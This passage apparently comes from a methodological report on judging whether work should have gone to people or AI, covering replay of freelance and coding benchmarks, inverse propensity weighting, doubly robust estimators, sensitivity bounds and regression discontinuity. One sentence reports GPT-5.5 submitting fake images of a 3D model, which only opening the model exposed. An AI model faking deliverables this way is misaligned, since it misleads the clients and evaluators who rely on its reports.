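Deferral did not clearly help on Galaxy Zoo, where the task was to tell smooth galaxies from others. The model got 84.3% right and the human 74.3%, and deferring 40% or more of the images to the human lowered accuracy. When the best method deferred only 10% or 20%, the human was more accurate than the model on those images, by 9.6 and 6.8 points respectively, but neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for 665 tests. Their conclusion that deferral would not improve on full automation goes too far, because such a strict correction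 can easily hide a real benefit.

On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues calculated the effect separately for male and female patients. When the model passed about a fifth of the images to human readers, the readers were 26.2 points more accurate than the model for male patients and 14.5 points more accurate for female patients. Only the effect for male patients remained significant after the correction, and the researchers inferred that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. The data don't support this inference, because the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 7 points for the 11.7-point difference between the sexes, which could therefore be due to chance. When the model passed on about 40% of the images, the effects were nearly equal, at 15.5 points for male patients and 14.0 for female patients.

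### What a valid replay requires

Replay can inform us about a past decision only if the AI behaves now as it would have then. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, state this condition formally for logs in which users chose between language models. The replayed outputs must follow the same distribution as the outputs the model would have produced in use. This holds if the stored input includes everything that affected the model's behaviour except its own randomness. Replay supplies only the missing output, so Jin and Syrgkanis add a small randomized experiment when the output's score depends on how a user would have reacted.

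*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which re-ran freelance projects with AI agents, shows how hard these conditions can be to meet. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers and assembled 240 projects, including architectural designs, animations and data analyses. They gave AI agents the same briefs and files, then asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

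Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best result had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. If an evaluator replayed a project from October 2025 with the July model, Anthropic's Fable 5, a client who rightly hired a person at the time could appear to have made a mistake. In the running example, if a newer model got 600 of the kept items right, the gain from keeping them would appear to be 6.25 points, although the original decisions were no worse. Adding those 600 to the older model's 1,050 successes would give an accuracy that describes neither model. An evaluator who wants to know who should handle such items in future should use the newer model, but should also run it on the delegated items.

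The AI also needs the tools it would have had if it had been given the item. Mazeika and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with two sets of tools, and it completed 1.7% of projects with a command line and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. That is four projects versus two, so the difference could be due to chance. The July agents had a larger advantage. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that a second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Some of the rise from 2.5% may therefore come from this review rather than from better models.

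Stored inputs can also differ from the original ones. The freelancers supplied the briefs for the Remote Labor Index after finishing the work, and the researchers asked them for clarifications and missing materials. An agent that starts from a tidied brief may have an easier job than one that receives the client's first message.

Another danger is that the AI sees the person's answer. A ticket may contain the person's notes, or a software project may already include her fix. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified therefore gives the model the problem description and the code from before the human fix, as Epoch AI explains. This doesn't help if the model was trained on the published fix. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of their projects private, checked that nobody could find the project descriptions by searching, and blocked websites that displayed some of the human work.

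Many AI systems give different answers on different runs. One run per item is enough to estimate average accuracy over many items, but not to tell whether the AI would reliably get a particular item right. For that, the evaluator needs to average several runs of the item. Counting an item as a success when any run succeeds would seriously overstate the AI's reliability. If the AI had an independent 65% chance of success on each run of a hard item, at least one of five runs would succeed 99.5% of the time. Jin and Syrgkanis average over repeated outputs in their theory, but their summarization and coding benchmarks store only one output for each model and task, so they treat those results as being about the stored outputs.

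The hardest tasks to replay are those that changed something when the person did them. Once a person has calmed an angry customer, no one can give the AI the same customer in the same mood. A full transcript doesn't solve this, because the customer's second message was a reply to the person's first answer, and the AI might have answered differently. Jin and Syrgkanis exclude repeated and adaptive interactions for this reason. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the remaining tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores on them would not imply that AI can automate whole professions.

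Leaving out kept items that are unsuitable for replay can reverse a result. In the running example, if only the easy kept items were suitable, the person would appear to be five points worse than the AI on the work she kept, when she is actually 12.5 points better.

An evaluator can at least calculate how much the missing runs could change the success rate. 新智元 reports that US export controls interrupted the Fable 5 runs after 218 of the 240 projects, so the 16.1% rate covered only those 218. If Fable 5 had failed on the remaining 22, the rate would have been 14.6%, and if it had succeeded on all of them, 23.8%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, gives 15.8%, which would fit 38 successes in 240.

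Replay isn't always cheap either. The July agents could spend up to $150 per project with Fable 5 and $50 with the other models, while the median project had cost $200 when a freelancer did it. Scoring also takes people's time. In the original study, three people judged each deliverable, taking 11.4 minutes on average. AI judges couldn't replace them in the July update because they overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model itself.

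These costs also affect estimates of what better allocation would save. Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much cheaper the 240 projects would be if each went to the cheapest option known to produce acceptable work. A real manager would save less, because their calculation relies on hindsight and omits the cost of failed AI attempts and of checking the results.

### When the person's work is the answer key

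After a replay, the evaluator has two answers for each kept item and needs a way to mark them. Marking them against the person's answer, which is already on file and which somebody probably accepted, makes the person right by definition. The AI can then at best tie, and the evaluator can never find a kept item that should have gone to the AI.

The size of this error depends on how often the person and the AI give the same wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, they do so whenever both are wrong, so the AI gets credit for the 100 kept items that neither got right. When questions have many possible answers, the two may never make the same mistake.

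| How the evaluator scores the kept items | Person right | AI right | Apparent gain from keeping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent reference answers | 650 of 800 | 550 of 800 | 12.5 points |
| Person's answers as reference, yes-or-no questions | 800 of 800 | 600 of 800 | 25 points |
| Person's answers as reference, mistakes never coincide | 800 of 800 | 500 of 800 | 37.5 points |
| Independent references, but only items the person got right | 650 of 650 | 500 of 650 | 23.1 points |

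The last row shows a related error, which can occur even when the reference answers are perfect. If the evaluator replays only work that the person completed successfully, the 50 misallocated items drop out because the person failed on all of them. Benchmarks built from finished work often have this problem. The Remote Labor Index contains samples that freelancers chose to sell and that passed a quality review, which reduced 550 projects to 240. Its results therefore measure how often an agent can match successful professional work, but not how often a client would have done better with the agent because the freelancer failed.

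Evaluators for the index also knew which deliverable was the human reference. They could rate the AI's work as better, but the scale had no option to record that the freelancer hadn't met the brief.

Galaxy Zoo has a subtler version of the problem. The reference answer is the majority view of 30 annotators, and the "human" is one of the 30 chosen at random. That annotator's vote counts towards the reference, which helps the human slightly. But the model was trained on majority labels, so its ten-point lead may partly come from predicting the majority view better than a single annotator does, rather than from classifying galaxies more accurately.

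SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems that people had already fixed. An automated grader tests each AI patch, and the human patches all pass its tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses fresh judgments instead of treating the human patches as the correct answers. Four maintainers from three of the projects the problems came from reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the original human ones without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them.

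The maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to being ready, and METR attributes much of the shortfall to differences in taste. The reviewers also lacked the usual automated checks and were looking at old problems. The result therefore doesn't mean that a third of the human patches were wrong, but it does show how much a perfect score for the person can depend on who sets the standard.

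Under the new standard, the AI patches' average acceptance rate was 34.9 points below their pass rate on the tests, a drop similar to the human patches' 32 points. The human lead therefore grew by about three points, whereas in the running example an independent reference makes it smaller. The tests had inflated both scores, so correcting only the human score would have been misleading.

To allow for disagreement among reviewers, METR divides each AI acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the AI acceptance rates are still 24.2 points below the test results, and roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. But the adjustment is based on only 47 human patches. The true human rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the model with 34% between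 42% and 62%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

METR also warns against reading the study as a fair comparison between people and AI. Each agent submitted one patch, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, but the reviewers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. A team that wants to know whether it should have given a problem to an agent would also have to replay the review process, and a maintainer's comments would depend on the agent's first patch.

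## Off-policy evaluation when the chance of delegation was recorded

Replay supplies the AI's results on kept items but not the person's results on delegated items. An evaluator can estimate both from a log that also records each item's propensity, its chance of going to the AI. This is off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one allocation rule to estimate how another rule would have done. The other rule can be "everything to the AI", "everything to the person" or any mixture of the two.

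Suppose an automatic router produced the log in the running example. It randomly sent each easy item to the AI with probability 0.9 and each hard item with probability 0.3, and it stored the probability for each item. The AI received 900 easy and 300 hard items, as before.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The person handled 100 of the 1,000 easy items, and a lottery picked which ones. They are a fair sample of the easy items, so each can stand for ten. Each hard item she handled stands for 1/0.7, or about 1.43 hard items. This is inverse propensity weighting, which goes back to a 1952 paper on sampling by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. With e for an item's propensity and n for the number of items, the estimates are

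all-AI accuracy = (1/n) × sum of D × A / e

all-human accuracy = (1/n) × sum of (1 − D) × H / (1 − e)

A mixed rule takes the AI's term for items it would delegate and the person's term for the rest.

| Rule | Easy items right | Hard items right | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything to the AI | 855 / 0.9 = 950 | 195 / 0.3 = 650 | 80% |
| Everything to the person | 90 / 0.1 = 900 | 560 / 0.7 = 800 | 85% |
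| Easy to the AI, hard to the person | 855 / 0.9 = 950 | 560 / 0.7 = 800 | 87.5% |

All three figures are correct. The method works without a theory of what makes an item difficult because, among items with propensity e, the log contains on average a share e of the successes the AI would have had, and dividing by e restores the total.

The same figures determine the average gains but not the number of misallocated items, which could be anywhere from 50 to 300 even with perfect estimates of both parties' accuracy on easy and hard items.

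Weighting makes the estimates noisier. Another run of the same router might have given the person 110 easy items, of which she got 99 right. Her success rate would be the same, but each easy item still counts ten times, so the estimate of all-human accuracy would rise from 85% to 89.5%. The standard error for all-human accuracy is 4.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about nine points either side. The log contains 800 items that she handled, but giving her 59 items chosen at random would be equally informative. The standard error is 2.2 points for all-AI accuracy and 1.3 for the mixed rule, which mostly assigns items as the router did.

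Analysts often cap the weights to reduce noise. A cap of five would lower the standard error for all-human accuracy to 2.6 points, but it would also lower the estimate to 62.5%, because the total would represent only half of the easy items. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n is safer. Without a cap, this would give 85.2% in the run with 110 easy items.

### Predicting the missing results

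The direct method uses the log to train a model that predicts the person's chance of success from an item's features, then averages the predictions over all items:

all-human accuracy = (1/n) × sum of m

where m is the predicted chance for each item. In the example, a model that knows the difficulty predicts 90% for easy items and 80% for hard ones, and the average is 85%. Each item counts once, so the estimate is much less noisy. But it is only as good as the model. One that ignored difficulty would predict the person's logged rate of 81.25% for every item, and the estimate would be 81.25% no matter how many items the log held.

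The doubly robust estimator starts with the prediction and uses weighting to correct its errors:

all-human accuracy = (1/n) × sum of [m + (1 − D) / (1 − e) × (H − m)]

The second term is zero for delegated items. For kept items it is the model's error, scaled up to represent similar items that the person never saw. If the model ignores difficulty, it predicts 81.25 successes on the 100 easy kept items and 568.75 on the 700 hard ones, but the person succeeded on 90 and 560. The weighted errors are 8.75 / 0.1 = 87.5 and −8.75 / 0.7 = −12.5, which add up to 75 items, or 3.75 percentage points. Adding this to 81.25% gives 85%.

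The name comes from a second protection. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero whatever weights multiply them. The next table shows all-human accuracy for all four combinations of right or wrong predictions and propensities. An analyst with the wrong propensities assumes 0.6 for every item.

| Predictions | Propensities | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
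| Right | Right | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong | Right | 81.25% | 85% | 85% |
| Right | Wrong | 85% | 81.25% | 85% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 81.25% | 81.25% | 81.25% |

Good predictions also remove most of the noise, because the large weights multiply small prediction errors instead of whole results. In the example, the standard error for all-human accuracy falls from 4.7 points to 1.7.

### Items that never go to one party

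Like the adjustment for recorded features, these methods require overlap. If the router sent every easy item to the AI, the weighting formula would return 40% for all-human accuracy, because it would count the person's 800 successes on hard items and none on easy ones. The true figure could be from 40% to 90%, depending on how she would do on the 1,000 items she never gets. The direct method is riskier here, because it would apply her 80% accuracy on hard items to the easy ones and return a plausible number with no warning.

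However, overlap matters only for the choices the new rule would make. The same log is enough to evaluate the rule "easy to the AI, hard to the person", because that rule never gives the person an easy item.

Estimates also become less precise when overlap nearly fails. If the router sent 99% of easy items to the AI, the person would handle about ten of them, and each would count a hundred times. The standard error for all-human accuracy would be 15 points with weighting and almost 5 with the doubly robust estimator.

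### Reasons the log doesn't contain

The other condition is that the propensity reflects everything that both influenced the choice and is related to the result. Suppose half of the hard items are awkward in a way that only a person would notice. A person who decides for herself delegates 10% of the awkward items and 50% of the others, which is still 30% of hard items overall. The AI would get 40% of the awkward items and 90% of the others right, which is still 65% overall.

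The AI now succeeds on 245 of the 300 hard items it receives, because most of them are not awkward. An analyst who divides by 0.3 gets 817 successes per 1,000 hard items instead of 650, and estimates all-AI accuracy at 88.3% when it is 80%. If the log recorded each item's true chance of delegation, 0.1 or 0.5, dividing by those chances would give the correct total, 20 / 0.1 + 225 / 0.5 = 650, even without a column for awkwardness. An analyst who has the true propensities therefore doesn't need a record of the reasons behind them.

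An automatic router can record the chance of delegation because it computes that probability itself. The recorded value is wrong only if something changes the assignment afterwards, such as moderators taking items back from the AI. People don't delegate at random and couldn't report their chance of delegating an item if asked. Analysts can only estimate it from the recorded features, which has all the weaknesses of adjusting an ordinary log.

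### Scoring a classifier on items where it abstained

Some classifiers can decline to answer, and a person may then take over. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, ask how accurate such a classifier would be if it had to answer everything, which is the same as all-AI accuracy. They imagine a hospital choosing between diagnostic services that pass uncertain scans to a radiologist. The vendors don't reveal their classifiers' predictions for those scans, but the hospital may sometimes have to rely on these predictions because the radiologist may also be unsure or may be biased.

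A classifier that decides when to abstain sees only the input, while a person might also have private knowledge. If the evaluator has the same input and the classifier never trained on the test labels, abstaining can't depend on the right answer except through the input. The evaluator can estimate the abstention probabilities if they are unknown, but every input must have some chance of getting an answer.

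Choe and colleagues tested the three estimators in a simulation with 2,000 items. One classifier would have been right 86% of the time if it had answered every item, and the other 74%, a difference of 12 points. On the items each chose to answer, their accuracy was 86% and 81%. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often each estimator's 95% confidence interval missed the true difference, which should happen 5% of the time.

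| Models used for predictions and propensities | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Combination of several flexible models | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the combined models, the doubly robust interval averaged 6 points wide and the weighting interval 12. With linear models (top row), the doubly robust interval missed the true value every time. The classifiers abstained near their decision boundaries, a pattern that linear models can't represent, so both the predictions and the propensities were wrong.

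They also compared real image classifiers on 5,000 photographs, scoring the predicted probabilities on a scale where higher is better. In one test, the two classifiers made identical predictions but abstained at random with different probabilities. The interval for the difference in their scores was −0.014 to 0.008, which correctly included zero. In another test, the true difference was about −0.029, just inside the interval of −0.051 to −0.028.

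Real systems usually abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold, rather than at random, so some inputs have no chance of an answer. Choe and colleagues also tested this case by comparing two versions of the same classifier, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, and the interval again included the true difference of zero. But they attribute this to luck, because the two versions abstained on similar photographs and would have had similar scores on them.

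They concede that their requirement is "at odds with the practical deployment" of such classifiers. Abstaining is supposed to protect users from unreliable answers, but it can also protect the vendor. They cite 16 incidents in which, according to US road-safety regulators, Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver seconds before a crash. They propose that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of the classifier that reveals its hidden answer in a small, agreed share of the cases where it would abstain.

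That seems workable for an audit, because nobody has to act on the revealed answers. A cooperative vendor could also let the evaluator rerun the classifier on every item. Estimating the person's accuracy on delegated items is harder, because some of those items have to go to her instead. The loss in accuracy can be small, though. If a router in the running example sorted perfectly by difficulty but departed from its rule at random for one item in twenty, the team's accuracy would be 87% instead of 87.5%.

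### Learning to route from logs of human decisions

If a company has never used an AI, its log has no delegated items, so every propensity for delegation is zero. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, show that such a log can still be useful when the task is to choose an action, such as a treatment or a discount. They weight each outcome by the inverse of the chance that the person chose the recorded action. If doctors give drug B to a quarter of similar patients, each recorded patient on drug B counts as four, and these patients' outcomes are used to estimate how an AI that prescribed drug B would do. This assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

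For each record with reward r, the estimated reward of a human-AI team is

k × (r − C) + (1 − k) × (q / p) × r

where k is the probability that the new router keeps the item for a person, C is the cost of the person's time, q is the AI's probability of choosing the recorded action, and p is the person's. Gao and colleagues trained the AI and the router together to maximise the total. They estimated p with a random forest and capped the weights at ten.

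One of their tests used sentences that five crowd workers had each labelled. The researchers hid most of the answers to imitate a log, trained the system on the rest, then scored it using the full set of labels. The score was one point for each correct decision, minus the cost of any human work.

| Cost of a human decision | People only | AI only | Team | Team that also chooses the worker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
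| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

When human work was free, the ordinary team did no better than people alone. Choosing which worker to use added 20 points, and the router never used the worst of the five, who was right 64% of the time. The drop in the people-only score as costs rise implies about 300 test items, so the best worker, with 93% accuracy, would have scored about 279 alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding a weak worker rather than from combining people with an AI. The team beat both people and the AI when a human decision cost 0.1, and by much more in an image-labelling test at a cost of 0.3, where it scored 79.2 against 66.5 for the AI and 53.8 for people.

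Because the researchers had the full labels, these scores measure real outcomes rather than off-policy estimates. They show that a router trained on weighted logs can work well, but they don't show how close the estimated reward was to the true reward. The method also assumes that people have no useful private knowledge.

### Language-model routers that log one result

Companies that offer several language models often use a router to pick one for each query, trading quality against price. Developers usually train routers on datasets where every model has answered every query. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) instead trains a router on logs that contain only one model's result for each query. The missing data are the same as in delegation between people and AI, except that all the parties are machines and there are more than two possible recipients.

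One of their two datasets, SPROUT, has 44,241 prompts with answers from 13 models. For each prompt they kept one model's result and discarded the rest. They then filled in the missing results with a doubly robust estimator and trained a router to choose the model with the best estimated value. The score is accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over ten trials.

| Router | No cost penalty | Medium penalty | High penalty |
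|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on all 13 results per prompt | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| One result, ignoring selection | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| One result, direct method | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| One result, doubly robust estimates, then prediction | 83.5 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| One result, doubly robust estimates, router trained on the final score | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |

With no cost penalty, the best router scored within about one point of the one trained on 13 times as much data. Tsiourvas and colleagues attribute the poor results in the second row to selection bias. But the direct method, which predicts each model's results separately and uses no propensities, closes most of the gap. Adding the doubly robust correction and then predicting in a similar way gains only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Training the router on the score it is supposed to maximise gains more.

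The simulated logs also break one of the method's assumptions. The researchers chose which result to keep with a probability that depended on whether each model had answered that prompt well, so a correct result was up to 2.7 times as likely to be kept as an incorrect one. A real router couldn't do this, because which models will be right isn't known in advance. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, a model that answered half of some kind of prompt correctly would appear to answer about 72% correctly, and no adjustment for the prompt's features would remove the error. The error would raise every model's apparent accuracy, though, and might leave their order mostly intact, which could be why the routers still chose well.

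Tsiourvas and colleagues estimated the propensities from the logs, although a working router could have stored them. A router can't store them when users pick the model themselves, as in the logs that Jin and Syrgkanis studied in 2026.

### How much hidden reasons could change the answer

When people made the choices, an analyst can ask how strong their unrecorded reasons would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, describes that strength with a single number, Γ, the largest factor by which the true odds of a choice can differ from the odds estimated from recorded features. A Γ of 1 means there are no hidden reasons. In the example, the estimated odds of delegation for a hard item are 3 to 7. If Γ is 2, the true odds for a particular item could be anywhere from half to double that, which means a probability between 18% and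 46% instead of exactly 30%.

Under this model, the success rate on unseen items lies between the observed rate divided by Γ and the observed rate multiplied by Γ, a result that Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) use in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. The person gets 90% of the easy items she keeps right, so with a Γ of 2 she would get between 45% and 100% of the easy delegated items right (the calculated upper limit is 180%, so it is capped at 100%). With the same calculation for hard items, all-human accuracy lies between 58.75% and 92.5%.

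When outcomes are either right or wrong, the assumption gives a much narrower range, because it limits the failure rate as well as the success rate. The person fails on 10% of easy kept items, so her failure rate on the easy delegated ones must lie between 5% and 20%, and her success rate between 80% and 95%. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their general method doesn't always give the tightest bounds. The next table applies both limits to the running example, separately for each party.

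| Γ | Everything to the AI | Everything to the person | Easy to the AI, hard to the person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 73.8–84.2% | 81.3–87.5% | 85.9–88.6% |
| 2 | 68.4–86.3% | 77.5–88.8% | 84.3–89.1% |
| 4 | 62.2–89.4% | 62.5–90.6% | 77.8–89.9% |
| No limit | 52.5–92.5% | 32.5–92.5% | 70.8–90.8% |

The conclusion that the person is more accurate than the AI holds only up to a Γ of about 1.3. The conclusion that sorting by difficulty would beat the current team's 85% holds up to almost 1.8. It holds up to a higher Γ because the new rule differs from the current allocation on only 400 items, and the log already has the outcomes under the new rule for the other 1,600.

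Guerdan and colleagues build their method on this point. They compare an existing decision policy with a proposed one when outcomes are known only for people the existing policy selected. Suppose both policies would turn away the same 40 of 100 patients. Nobody knows whether that was correct, but the policies are either both right or both wrong about each patient, so these patients don't affect the difference in accuracy. Calculating a separate accuracy range for each policy and then subtracting would add 80 percentage points of uncertainty, 40 from each policy, that a direct comparison avoids.

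Guerdan and colleagues applied this method to about 48,000 synthetic records based on a real programme of extra care for high-risk patients. Doctors had made the enrolment decisions with the help of a risk score, and the researchers tested whether the score alone would do better. They measured how often a decision to turn a patient away was correct. The direct comparison favoured the existing arrangement in every subgroup except white patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. Because the data are synthetic, the researchers don't draw conclusions about the programme itself. In their simulations, the bounds failed when the hidden reasons were stronger than the chosen limit allowed.

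Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use the same sensitivity model to decide which items an AI should take over. As in the earlier work on logs of human decisions, the propensity is the person's chance of choosing an action. With a given Γ, an item that would count w times under ordinary weighting can count anywhere between

1 + (w − 1) / Γ and 1 + Γ × (w − 1)

times. An item with a weight of 10 could thus count between 5.5 and 19 times when Γ is 2. Their algorithm finds the weights that make the new system look worst, then chooses the router and the AI's policy that do best against those weights.

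Gao and Yin illustrate this with two equally common kinds of patient who look identical in the records. If outcomes are restated as gains, treating the first kind gains 2 points, not treating the second kind gains 1 point, and the wrong choice for either gains nothing. A doctor who can usually tell them apart makes the better choice 80% of the time and averages 1.2 points. An AI that treated everyone would average 1.0, but the treated patients in the log averaged 1.6, so ordinary weighting would favour replacing the doctor. The doctor's hidden knowledge corresponds to a Γ of 4, which Gao and Yin use to put the AI's average between 1 and 4 points. Because the bottom of that range is below the doctor's 1.2, the algorithm correctly keeps the doctor.

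The upper end of that range is impossible, because no patient can gain more than 2 points. It appears because the example doesn't require the weights to add up to the number of patients. The full method divides by the sum of the weights, which here would narrow the range to between 1 and about 1.9.

Ranges can get much wider than this. In one simulation, Gao and Yin set Γ to about 12, which means that an action with an estimated probability of 50% could have a true probability anywhere from 8% to 92%. Their method improved on its baseline when the assumed Γ was near the true one. When the assumed Γ was too small, their method did about as well as methods that ignored hidden reasons.

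We can't determine the right value of Γ from the log, but we can use a recorded feature to get a sense of its scale. If the example's log had omitted difficulty, the AI's failure rate would have been 12.5% on delegated items and 31.25% on kept ones, a ratio of 2.5. An unrecorded reason as influential as difficulty would therefore need a Γ of 2.5. At that value, we couldn't tell whether the person is more accurate than the AI or whether sorting by difficulty would help.

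## Natural experiments from cutoffs and chance assignment

Even a detailed log may not record all the reasons people had for their choices. But sometimes an allocation depends partly on something almost unrelated to the item. A router may send an item to a person because the item scored 0.61 and the cutoff was 0.60, or a court may give a case to a lenient judge because she was on duty that night. Researchers call these situations natural experiments because they provide some of the randomness of an experiment without anyone having planned one.

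### Items on either side of a cutoff

Many routers score each item and send everything above a cutoff to a person. This leaves no overlap, so an evaluator can't use inverse propensity weighting. The evaluator can instead use regression discontinuity, which Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced in 1960 to study whether public recognition helped students win scholarships. Items just above the cutoff are nearly identical to items just below it. If the success rate jumps at the cutoff, the change of party is the likely cause.

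Suppose a router in the running example scores each item with its probability of being hard, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half the items are still hard. On items with score s, the AI gets (95 − 30s)% right and the person gets (90 − 10s)% right. The router sends items above 0.6 to the person, so the AI handles 1,200 items, as before.

| Comparison | AI right | Person right | Person's lead |
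|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success rates in the log | 86% | 82% | −4 points |
| Items at the cutoff | 77% | 84% | 7 points |
| All kept items | 71% | 82% | 11 points |
| All delegated items | 86% | 87% | 1 point |
| All items | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

The log gives the first row directly, and a regression discontinuity analysis can recover the second. With K for the score and c for the cutoff,

average of H − A at K = c equals (average Y just above c) − (average Y just below c)

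This holds if the average result each party would get changes smoothly with the score at the cutoff (the continuity assumption). The evaluator doesn't need to know what makes items hard or what people noticed about them, because only the score determined who handled each item.

Very few items lie exactly at the cutoff, so the evaluator has to use items near it. On the 200 items on either side of 0.6, the AI would score 78.5% and the person 83.5%. The person's lead would be 5 points instead of 7 because the two groups still differ slightly in difficulty. Analysts usually fit a line to the results on each side and extend both lines to the cutoff, which would remove this error here. But the resulting estimate would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish a 7-point lead from none. Detecting a lead of that size reliably would take around 20,000 items.

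### Checking the continuity assumption

The evaluator can't test continuity directly because one party's results are missing on each side of the cutoff. But if continuity holds, certain patterns should be absent, and Palomba and colleagues describe three checks for such patterns.

The evaluator can use three checks to test the assumption that only the party handling the item changes at the cutoff. The first is to count the items at each score. If support staff know that tickets scoring above 0.6 come to them, they might change a ticket's category to lower its score, and tickets would pile up just below 0.6. The second is to look at features that the allocation can't have affected, such as the length of the customer's message, which shouldn't jump at the cutoff. The third is to look for jumps in the success rate at other scores, where the same party handles the items on both sides. Even if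 the evaluator finds no problems, the assumption could still be false. For example, the company might give people extra time for every ticket above 0.6.

Palomba and colleagues also warn that people may try harder on items that a model has passed to them, citing an experiment in which telling people that the model had deferred changed their accuracy. If they do, the estimate would still describe how people perform on items the router sends them, which is what matters if the company moves the cutoff slightly. But it could overstate how well people would perform if they went back to handling everything.

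### What the estimates looked like in practice

Palomba and colleagues propose this design for evaluators who lack the model's predictions on kept items. They first tried it on synthetic data with about 10,000 test items, moving the cutoff so that the model handled between 10% and 90% of them. The next table gives results for the most accurate routing method. Its last column is a check, calculated for this report from the team's accuracy at neighbouring cutoffs. For example, when the model's share rose from 50% to 70%, the team's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 81.4%. That 7.8-point loss came from a fifth of the items, so the person was about 39 points more accurate than the model on those items.

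| Model's share of items | Estimated lead of the person at the cutoff | Lead implied by team accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | −35.6 points | −34 points |
| 40% | −34.5 points | −8 points |
| 50% | 28.8 points | 24 points |
| 60% | 48.5 points | 39 points |
| 80% | 47.9 points | 41 points |

The estimates are mostly close to the check, except at 40%, where the p-value implies a standard error of about 18 points. The lead changes sign between 40% and 50%, which is also where the team was most accurate. This makes the design useful for adjusting a router, which should send the model more items if the model is better at the cutoff and fewer if the person is.

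On the four real datasets, most of the estimates were not statistically significant. One exception was in the hate-speech data, where the person's estimated lead was 34.8 points when the model handled 90% of posts. The standard error was roughly 8.5 points, even with about 5,000 test posts. When Palomba and colleagues instead used the model's predictions on the kept posts, they could estimate the person's average lead on those posts with a standard error of under 3 points. The 34.8-point estimate is probably too high. The team's accuracy at neighbouring cutoffs implies a lead of about 22 points, and with so many tests to correct for, only unusually large estimates could reach significance.

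In the galaxy images, several estimates significantly favoured the model, but accuracy also jumped at scores where there was no switch between person and model. The router had given many galaxies almost the same score, so a tiny difference in score could accompany a large difference in accuracy. The other three real datasets showed no significant false jumps, which Palomba and colleagues took as a sign that their estimates were robust. This is weak reassurance, because noise can hide false jumps as well as real effects.

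### Away from the cutoff

The estimate applies only at the cutoff, because elsewhere the log has only one party's results on comparable items. In the example, the person's 7-point lead at 0.6 shows that she should get more items, but not how many more. The best cutoff is 0.25, which would raise the team's accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%. Delegation also gains nothing over all-human work, but the lead can't show this because the comparison depends on items far below the cutoff.

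A second cutoff would help. If one team used 0.4 and another 0.6, the AI would handle items between those scores in one team and people would handle them in the other. Palomba and colleagues suggest combining such data when the teams have similar experts and the same model. A company that has moved its cutoff could compare the periods before and after the move, as long as neither the model nor the mix of items changed.

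The design rarely suits people who decide for themselves what to delegate, because they don't record a score that determines the choice. Asking them to rate each item and delegating everything above a certain rating wouldn't solve this, because someone who wanted to keep an item could give it a lower rating.

A cutoff can still be useful if a tool only recommends who should handle each item. Suppose that at a score of 0.6 the recommendation changes from AI to person, the share of items people delegate drops from 60% to 40%, and the success rate rises by 1.4 points. The recommendation changes who handles a fifth of the items at that score, so the person's success rate on those items is 1.4 / 0.2, or 7 points, higher than the AI's. The evaluator has to assume that the recommendation affects results only by changing who handles the item, and that nobody responds to a recommendation by doing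 the opposite.

### Lenient and strict judges

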